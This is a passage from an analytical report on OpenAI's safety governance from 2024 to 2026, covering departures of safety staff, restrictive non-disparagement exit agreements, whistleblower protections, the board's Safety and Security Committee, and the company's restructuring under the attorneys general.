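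The 6% is probably too low for the company as a whole, because people do not always update their online profiles and many of the best-known people who left had never signed the letter. Those who refused to support Altman may have been especially likely to leave. But OpenAI had only about 770 employees at the time, so roughly 70 did not sign. Even if all of them had left, the total would have been about 110 people, or 14%. Unless the employment data missed many departures, or Kokotajlo's count was badly wrong, safety staff left at a much higher rate than their colleagues.

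This comparison answers the objection that the departures were just normal turnover at a growing company, but it does not show why people left. Several of those who left belonged to the Superalignment team, which dissolved in May 2024, and any company that closes a research team will lose some of that team's researchers. Rival AI companies were also eager to hire people with their skills.

The bigger gap in the evidence is that Kokotajlo's figure of 16 leaves out anyone OpenAI hired for AGI safety work during the year. He counted how many of a fixed group of people were still there, so the figure may understate the total number of AGI safety staff in August 2024.

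OpenAI had about 1,700 employees by September 2024, according to Sherwood News, more than twice as many as the previous November. The 30 people working on AGI safety had been about 4% of a staff of 770. To keep that share as it grew to 1,700, OpenAI would have needed about 66 people on AGI safety, or 50 more than the 16 who stayed. With no new safety hires, the share would have fallen to just under 1%. OpenAI did not publish the actual share, so it could be anywhere in that range or above it.

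Headcount also doesn't account for experience. A company can replace departing staff within months, but new researchers, even if equally talented, will know less about its models and will need longer to gain the same influence over its decisions. Schulman had been at OpenAI since its founding, Brundage for over six years and Adler for four. Influence mattered at OpenAI, where the Superalignment team's access to computing power had depended on Sutskever's standing, according to people familiar with the team.

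### AGI Readiness and the mission alignment role

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, and the team he led, AGI Readiness, closed at the same time. He had advised the company on its own ability to handle increasingly powerful AI and considered how well the rest of the world could manage it, including by regulating OpenAI.

According to Brundage, the teams he led at OpenAI started its programme for outside experts to attack its models and led the work on its first several system cards, the documents that describe a model's risks and how the company tested it. Both practices resemble commitments OpenAI made at the White House in 2023. Closing the team did not end either practice, but it split up a group that had helped establish them.

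OpenAI had already separated the economic research group from AGI Readiness and was moving it under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. The company spread the remaining staff among other teams. Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, to transfer some projects to the Mission Alignment team Achiam was building.

In his farewell post, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He gave no firm answer to the separate question of whether the company was on track to be ready in time. He called recent additions to the board steps in the right direction and said he was excited to see OpenAI "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes".

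Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, about a month before Brundage left, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. It was therefore not originally a replacement for AGI Readiness. Its purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This was broader than testing models or researching how to control them, and it could include a good deal of internal communication. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also lost Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, and two senior researchers.

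The new team lasted about sixteen months. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*).

Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI. He said he had no specific reason and had been thinking about it for a long time, according to *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He thought people could now pursue the mission outside the leading labs too. OpenAI had not named a successor at the time. Nothing in his explanation suggests that he left in protest, although the article presents his exit as part of a split between safety and commerce.

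Other safety leaders left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and many commercial executives were also leaving. One of Axios' sources called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI replaced Heidecke's role with one covering both research and safety.

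Putting one executive in charge of both safety and model development could help safety researchers work more closely with the people who build the models. It could also make safety easier to sacrifice when the two conflict, because there would be no separate head of safety to object. The reorganisation alone is not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

Outsiders can find it hard to establish even whether a team exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, once led by Madry, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). These changes came well after the federal policy turn, so they are not evidence about 2024, but they do show that the role OpenAI created that year did not last.

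### Whether safety capacity moved elsewhere

Many people who left OpenAI continued to work on safety. Sherwood News reports that Leike, Schulman and Bills joined Anthropic. Ngo planned to do mostly independent research on governance and alignment. Brundage intended to start or join a nonprofit to study AI policy and campaign for better rules.

Some safety staff may have become more useful after leaving. Techniques that researchers develop at Anthropic can help other companies if Anthropic publishes them. An independent expert can criticise every developer and recommend regulation without a financial interest in the result. Brundage made this argument, and thought that policy research was more likely than technical safety work to benefit from being done outside AI companies.

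Kokotajlo told Goldman that he still had friends at OpenAI working on AGI safety, and that some former Superalignment staff had moved to other teams there where they could pursue similar projects.

OpenAI's commitments covered its own models. A researcher at Anthropic cannot examine an unreleased OpenAI model, write the Preparedness team's monthly report or argue against a launch in an OpenAI meeting. Independent researchers have the same problem. Brundage wrote that he would lose access to some information about the most advanced systems by leaving. He also thought that OpenAI needed people inside the company to push for good policy.

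Adler's argument about racing makes the transfer look even less reassuring. If careful researchers leave competing developers for one company, the least careful developer may become more dangerous even though the total number of safety researchers stays the same. How much this matters depends on whether OpenAI replaced the people it lost and gave their replacements similar authority.

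## Departure agreements that restricted criticism

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who resigned to sign a contract that barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing the contract's terms. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a share in the company's value that they had already earned.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed OpenAI's departure agreement on 17 May 2024, three days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Within a week, OpenAI promised to drop the agreement's restrictions on criticism.

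### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI employees often receive most of their expected pay as equity that they earn gradually, or "vest". Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs a company that handles staff equity, a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three. Most people in the technology industry treat vested equity like salary they have already received.

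Under an unusual condition in the same agreement, anyone who left had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims", or OpenAI would cancel all their units, including the vested ones. A general release is usually only a promise not to sue over past events, but this one had to be in a form "acceptable to the Company", which allowed OpenAI to add other terms. Even new employees who read the condition carefully could have expected to give up only the right to sue.

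They saw the rest when they resigned. The papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to departing staff consisted of a letter repeating the 60-day rule and a much longer release, with these main terms:

- The person gave up nearly all legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for unpaid bonuses, discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers.
- They promised not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about OpenAI, its officers, directors or investors to anyone else.
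- They promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family.
- They promised not to reveal confidential information, which OpenAI defined broadly enough to include its policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies".
- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees. The person would also owe damages for any harm to the company.

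Departing OpenAI employees who signed these agreements kept their vested equity, which they thought they already owned. OpenAI offered them no severance pay or other new benefit for signing. It could still reclaim the equity if they breached the agreement, even many years later.

The ban on criticism covered only statements made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It exempted legal duties and certain labour rights, but had no exemption for true statements or safety warnings.

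Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that even acknowledging OpenAI's departure agreement would breach it. The release that Vox later published is slightly narrower, since it bans disclosing the agreement's terms but not its existence. This makes little difference in practice, because a former employee who explained their silence by saying they had promised not to criticise OpenAI would be disclosing one of the terms.

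Although the letter gave people 60 days to sign a release, the release itself expired after seven, which left very little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk what could be millions of dollars. According to Vox, one employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

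When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and instead threatened that he would be unable to sell it. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so staff depend on "tender offers", occasional sales that the company arranges. The 2023 agreement let OpenAI decide who could take part. Someone shut out of every tender offer would still own their equity but might have no way to turn it into money.

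OpenAI could also reduce a former employee's units to zero. Vox described this power as applying to any employee the company dismissed, but the 2023 agreement allowed it only if OpenAI removed the person as a member on one of several grounds. One ground was OpenAI's good-faith judgement that keeping the person as a member would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and the company might have argued that this applied to a prominent critic.

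### The choice facing someone who left

Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, said in an online discussion that the equity he could lose was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. When asked what he meant, he explained that the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. A forum user called simeon_c, who wanted donors to compensate Kokotajlo, had started the discussion.

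He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in the future, although he had no particular accusation he was waiting to publish. He wasn't sure what he would want to say, was "a bit scared of media attention", and was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Even after refusing, he could not say everything, because he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

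Few people would refuse to sign, even if they doubted that OpenAI would carry out its threat. Suppose someone has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI will cancel it if they refuse. Refusing has an expected cost of $200,000, and most people would give up more than that to avoid a small chance of losing nearly everything. If they sign, they lose nothing immediately. The harm comes later, and much of it falls on other people, who never hear what the former employee knows.

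The threat could work even if it was legally weak. One participant in the discussion doubted that a court would let OpenAI take vested equity from someone for refusing to sign. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to do so was "egregious and unusual". But an employee would have to risk the equity to find out whether a court would allow it. Anyone who signed and later challenged the terms would have to do so in private arbitration, where the loser would generally pay the winner's legal fees.

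Participants in the discussion disagreed about how harmful such agreements are. One argued that people who sign them should not lead AI safety organisations or work on AI policy. Another replied that ordinary non-disclosure agreements are common and harmless, because they protect specific information and leave people free to give their opinions. He thought secret non-disparagement agreements were much worse, particularly for people whose silence others might take as approval. I find this distinction persuasive. A company needs to protect its trade secrets, but it can do that without stopping former staff from calling it reckless.

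### What Altman and other executives knew

OpenAI had not responded to Piper's questions when her first article appeared. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

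The next day, Altman admitted that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. He called the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai", and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

In a second article, which Vox published on 22 May, Piper compared this statement with company documents. All three signatures on the 2023 agreement, which contained the 60-day rule and the control over tender offers, were Altman's. He had signed once for the company that manages the equity and twice, under a power of attorney, for the people who hold it. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

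The signatures show that Altman approved the rules, but not that he had read them. The condition is in the middle of a technical section on vesting, in an agreement more than 50 pages long, and chief executives often sign documents their lawyers have prepared. He could also have known about the clause without knowing how staff were using it to pressure people. At best, though, he did not notice that he was approving a power to cancel his employees' earned pay.

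Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, is harder to excuse. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, he said that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. But he signed a 2024 separation letter as general counsel. The letter was short and plainly told the departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Kwon may have signed a standard form without thinking about it, but his role made him the executive most responsible for knowing what it meant.

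### What OpenAI gave up

On 22 May OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would also release former employees from existing clauses, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. It apologised for changing the language so late. The next day it told former staff in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not cancel them, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

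OpenAI's descriptions of who was free to speak differed slightly. Bloomberg reported in May that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees, which fits the exception for mutual clauses. In August a spokesperson, quoted in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), said that OpenAI had voided the provisions in May for "all current and former employees". Either OpenAI had dropped the exception by then or the spokesperson was simplifying. The exception could matter a great deal, because senior people who negotiated their own terms are probably more likely to have a mutual clause and may know the most.

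There is no good evidence that OpenAI ever took back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo had expected to lose his, but he left in April, so his 60 days could not have run out before OpenAI abandoned the threat in late May. Piper's second article, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, did not identify anyone whose units OpenAI had cancelled. The claim that OpenAI never cancelled any still rests on the company's word, and the threat could have silenced people without being carried out.

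The May announcement left two problems unsolved. OpenAI did not promise to let every former employee take part in tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox only that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. Confidentiality duties also remained, so a former employee could now say that OpenAI neglected safety but might still break a contract by disclosing staffing figures or internal policies as evidence.

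### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter asking for broader protection for employees who warn about AI risks. The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments about them and none to tell the public. It argued that employees can fill this gap, but that broad confidentiality agreements stop them.

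They also explained that existing whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. An employee who thought their company was about to release a dangerous model might have no legal violation to report.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
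2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already granted much of the first request two weeks earlier. The fourth was the most controversial, because it would sometimes allow employees to publish information they had promised to keep secret. A company could reasonably worry that staff would exaggerate a risk or reveal something useful to a rival. The signatories partly accepted this concern, agreeing that employees should avoid unnecessary disclosures and use an anonymous channel first if an adequate one existed. Until one did, they wanted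 employees to be free to go public.

Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, of whom four still worked at OpenAI and two had left. They may have feared retaliation or not wanted publicity. OpenAI's promise to stop enforcing non-disparagement clauses evidently did not make them all comfortable using their names.

Three well-known computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

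### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

That same month, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. In a follow-up letter to the SEC's chair, dated 1 July and made public on 13 July, their lawyer asked the agency to investigate OpenAI under Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities law violations to the SEC (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns*, 2024).

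The lawyer alleged four violations: OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC; staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities; OpenAI required secrecy about unlawful agreements; and it made employees give up the awards that the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers.

The release that Vox published fits only some of these allegations. It expressly allowed people who signed it to file charges with, and give information to, any state or federal agency, so it is hard to read as a complete ban on contacting the SEC. But it also required them to give up money they might recover through a government case. OpenAI could argue that this meant money from the company and not an SEC award, but an employee without a lawyer might easily have understood it to cover both. The published release is not enough to show whether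 the allegations were true, because the complaint also concerned other agreements and OpenAI had used several versions of its exit papers.

OpenAI's changes in May would not necessarily protect it from a penalty. The lawyer pointed to the SEC's 2015 case against KBR, an engineering company that the agency penalized even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact former signatories. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from reporting to the SEC.

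The SEC responded to the OpenAI complaint, according to the whistleblowers' lawyer, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*).

The letter also relied on Biden's AI order, arguing that it required agencies to enforce existing law against AI companies. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed that argument. The revocation did not affect the SEC rule, which rests on separate whistleblower legislation.

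### The senators' questions

In July 2024 a group of senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether it would keep its promise to give 20% of its computing power to safety research.

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for years, wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked for copies of any revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also addressed the allegation that employees needed OpenAI's consent to give information to federal authorities, asking how many had requested it and whether the company had granted it. Grassley's office had requested records twice in July.

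OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, Press Herald reported. OpenAI had also set up an "Integrity Line" for employees to report concerns. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, were not satisfied with OpenAI's answers to the Schatz group and asked for more detail about the line. An internal hotline can help a worried employee, but it gives the public little assurance unless people outside the company can check how reports are handled.

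### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had restricted criticism. In July 2024, after public claims that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to sign a secret non-disparagement agreement, cofounder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the company had used such terms. He said they had been standard in its severance agreements and had also appeared in some employment contracts outside the United States. He also said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since the start of June.

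McCandlish said that anyone who had signed an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Anthropic's terms put less pressure on departing employees to sign than OpenAI's did. Employees who refused Anthropic's severance agreement gave up extra money, while OpenAI threatened to take something its staff had already earned. But a secret promise not to criticise the company has a similar effect on the public either way, because outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee is silent by choice. Anthropic started removing its clauses about ten days after OpenAI's announcement, so the controversy at OpenAI probably influenced the decision.

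### Whether this counts as erosion in 2024

The restrictions existed years before OpenAI made its main safety commitments in 2023. Kwon dated the equity provision to 2019, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* traces the company's lifelong bans on criticism back to at least 2017. These dates are compatible, because OpenAI could have required departing staff to stay silent before it had equity it could threaten to take away.

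OpenAI used departure agreements to pressure people in spring 2024, but by the end of the year its staff were freer to criticise it than they had been at the beginning. Anthropic's staff were also freer to criticise their company. The agreements should therefore not be counted as a commitment that OpenAI weakened in 2024. These changes happened before the US election, mainly because of journalists and former employees. The complaint to the SEC came only after OpenAI had changed its policy.

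The restrictions had nevertheless made OpenAI's other commitments harder to enforce. For example, Kahn's sources on the Superalignment team's computing power stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing equity. If they had been free to speak under their own names from the start, the public might have learned of the shortage while OpenAI still had time to correct it.

The change also makes it harder to compare 2024 with earlier years. Former employees criticised OpenAI much more openly after May, which could mean that its conduct had become worse, that more people were free to speak, or both. For the same reason, the lack of public complaints before 2024 is weak evidence that staff were satisfied. Events with known dates, such as the closure of a team, are better evidence of a decline than the number of critics, because they don't depend on who was free to speak.

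### Whistleblower law since 2024

California has since adopted part of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if the developer has broken no other law, which addresses the main gap the signatories had identified. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the response.

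The protection is still narrower than what the signatories proposed. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who noticed a danger might not be covered. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press.

Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would prohibit retaliation against people who report security flaws or dangers to public safety, and prevent companies from using contracts to make them waive that protection. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

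## Board oversight and OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company

OpenAI's board had the power to enforce the company's safety promises even when its staff could not. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's directors could legally overrule the company's managers and act against its investors' wishes. They used this power to dismiss Altman in November 2023 but had to take him back within days. During 2024 a new board built up a safety committee while also planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped the most drastic part of that plan in 2025, under pressure from two state attorneys general.

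### The structure OpenAI chose in 2019

OpenAI started in 2015 as a research lab with no products. Donors gave it $137 million in cash, but by 2019 it expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, according to OpenAI (2024). It therefore set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give employees equity while the nonprofit stayed in charge.

When it announced the new company, OpenAI (2019) described several protections for its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

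The company's main legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, rather than to its investors. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The directors of an ordinary company could hardly keep such a promise, because it might mean giving up the business.

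OpenAI also capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. If someone invested $10 million and their share of the profits came to $3 billion, they would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. A cap this high would matter only if OpenAI were extraordinarily successful, for example if it built AGI and earned more than any company before it. Investors would otherwise have the most to lose from caution in that case, but once they reached the cap, they would gain nothing from further profit.

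OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft had rights to much of OpenAI's technology but not to AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell it.

### The board dismisses Altman and takes him back

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, stating that it "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI" (Fortune, 2024). It said he had not been candid with the directors. Most of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to rehire him. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats.

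The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the old board had removed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their rights, but quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. They also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

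The dismissal is therefore poor evidence that the old board thought OpenAI's models were dangerous. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. The dismissal is still relevant to safety, because directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know, and they will have trouble overseeing safety testing if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

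In March 2024 Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). They later argued more broadly that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves when under pressure to make a profit. The new board rejected their account of events and relied on WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal.

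This reply addresses the old board's motives but not the argument about incentives. In November 2023 the directors had full legal control of OpenAI, but their decision to fire Altman was reversed after four days because the company could not function without its staff and its largest investor, both of which had a great deal of money at stake. Profit may not have been their only reason for resisting, since the board had explained very little and many employees probably believed in Altman. A better-prepared board might have prevailed. Still, the episode showed that the nonprofit had much less control in practice than it had legally.

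In March 2024 OpenAI returned Altman to the board and added three directors with experience of running large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. These reforms are sensible, but directors may still hesitate to dismiss Altman, because when the board did so in November 2023 he was reinstated within days and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

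### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after news broke that OpenAI was dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI (2024) announced a new Safety and Security Committee. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, also chaired the committee, and its other first members were Adam D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices.

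OpenAI's new safety committee was a small group of directors who would review safety decisions. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) presented it as a replacement for the safety team that Altman had just dismantled, but it did not replace the team's lost research.

Altman's membership was a weakness because he would have helped advise the board on his own decisions. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release a model, and the board can reverse that decision.

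Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety, joined the board and the committee on 8 August, according to OpenAI (2024).

On 16 September Kolter became chair of what was now an "independent Board oversight committee", according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman left the committee. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that the committee, which previously could only make recommendations, would supervise the evaluation of new models and could delay a launch. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described this as the authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved".

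This was an improvement, because previously no group of directors independent of the chief executive had the job of checking release decisions. It is also good evidence against the view that OpenAI weakened every safeguard it had in 2024.

The committee's independence had limits. Its members were still OpenAI directors, and its powers came from a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has never published. At the time, the board could have changed the resolution without telling anyone.

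The best evidence that the committee has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reported this testimony and called it encouraging. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether any of this happened in 2024.

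The campaign also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, so they probably depend on the company's employees for test results. They can reject a weak safety case managers bring them, but they will find it much harder to discover a problem the managers have missed.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In the month Altman left the committee, news broke that he planned to remove the nonprofit board's control of the company and receive equity worth billions of dollars, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

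In October 2024, OpenAI raised about $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional company. When OpenAI changed its plans in May 2025, Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* raised the question of whether the company now owed investors $26.6 billion, a sum that must include later investments.

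Investors might never have used the right to reclaim their money, and they had good reasons to want OpenAI to survive. But the terms put the board in a difficult position, because it had a duty to decide whether converting would serve the mission, and the company might have to return billions of dollars if the board decided against it.

OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for shares at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would hire staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

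OpenAI justified the plan mainly by its need for capital. Major companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and investors willing to fund OpenAI on that scale wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI also said that many other companies use the same legal form, and that the plan would make its nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history. The need for capital was real, and a developer that cannot afford to train leading models has less influence over how safely the industry develops them.

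OpenAI complained that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". In 2019 it had presented this restriction as a protection, because it wanted directors to put the mission first even if investors lost everything.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concluded that, under the plan, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no special say over the business. The corporation's directors could have weighed safety against profit. The nonprofit would also have lost its right to govern AGI, and the Charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival would have lapsed unless the corporation chose to adopt it. Fortune (2024) expected the limits on investors' returns to change too, and OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that it would remove them.

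If OpenAI's charity had given up control of the business, the public would have lost a way to enforce the mission. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf and can intervene if a charity that controls a business neglects its purpose. Without the charity in control, only the corporation's shareholders could have sued over its public purpose, and shareholders rarely sue a company for putting profit first.

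It is hard to say how much the nonprofit should have received in return. Buyers usually pay extra for shares that give them control of a company. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, estimated in October 2024 that control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion, according to The Markup (2025). In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit might get a stake worth about $30 billion. If both figures were right, the nonprofit would have received no more for everything it gave up than control alone was worth. But Weissman was campaigning against the deal, and the reported stake was only a rumour.

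Two former safety leaders at OpenAI, Brundage and Leike, criticised the plan within a day. Brundage warned of "red flags" and worried that a rich nonprofit would leave the corporation free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He argued that the mission had to govern decisions about the products, including safety measures. A charity that funds hospitals and schools may do a lot of good, but it cannot stop the release of a dangerous model.

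The legal right to control the for-profit was valuable even if the nonprofit hardly used it, because it gave the attorneys general something to defend in 2025. Weissman himself later said there was no evidence of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit's directors had tried once to replace the chief executive and had failed.

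At the end of 2024 the nonprofit still controlled OpenAI. The company had proposed a structure with weaker oversight but had not yet adopted it. OpenAI published the plan after the presidential election, but it cannot have conceived the plan in response to the result, because the first reports of the plan and the October funding came before the election.

### What the attorneys general changed

OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so officials in both states had a say in the plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after reading news of the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her office worked with the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

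On 5 May 2025, after talks with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, which would still become a public benefit corporation. Critics were not satisfied. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had already petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to act. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable purpose.

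OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company agreed to a list of conditions, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out in full. Delaware's conditions are very similar. The most important for safety are these:

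- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation, but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.
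- Only the nonprofit can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve on the nonprofit's board alone.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of the corporation's mission, a change of control, or a material cut in its own special voting rights.

OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. Taylor, still the chair, wrote when the deal closed that the changes OpenAI had made after talking to the attorneys general had left both the company and the public better off.

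The table compares the three structures and draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's analysis.

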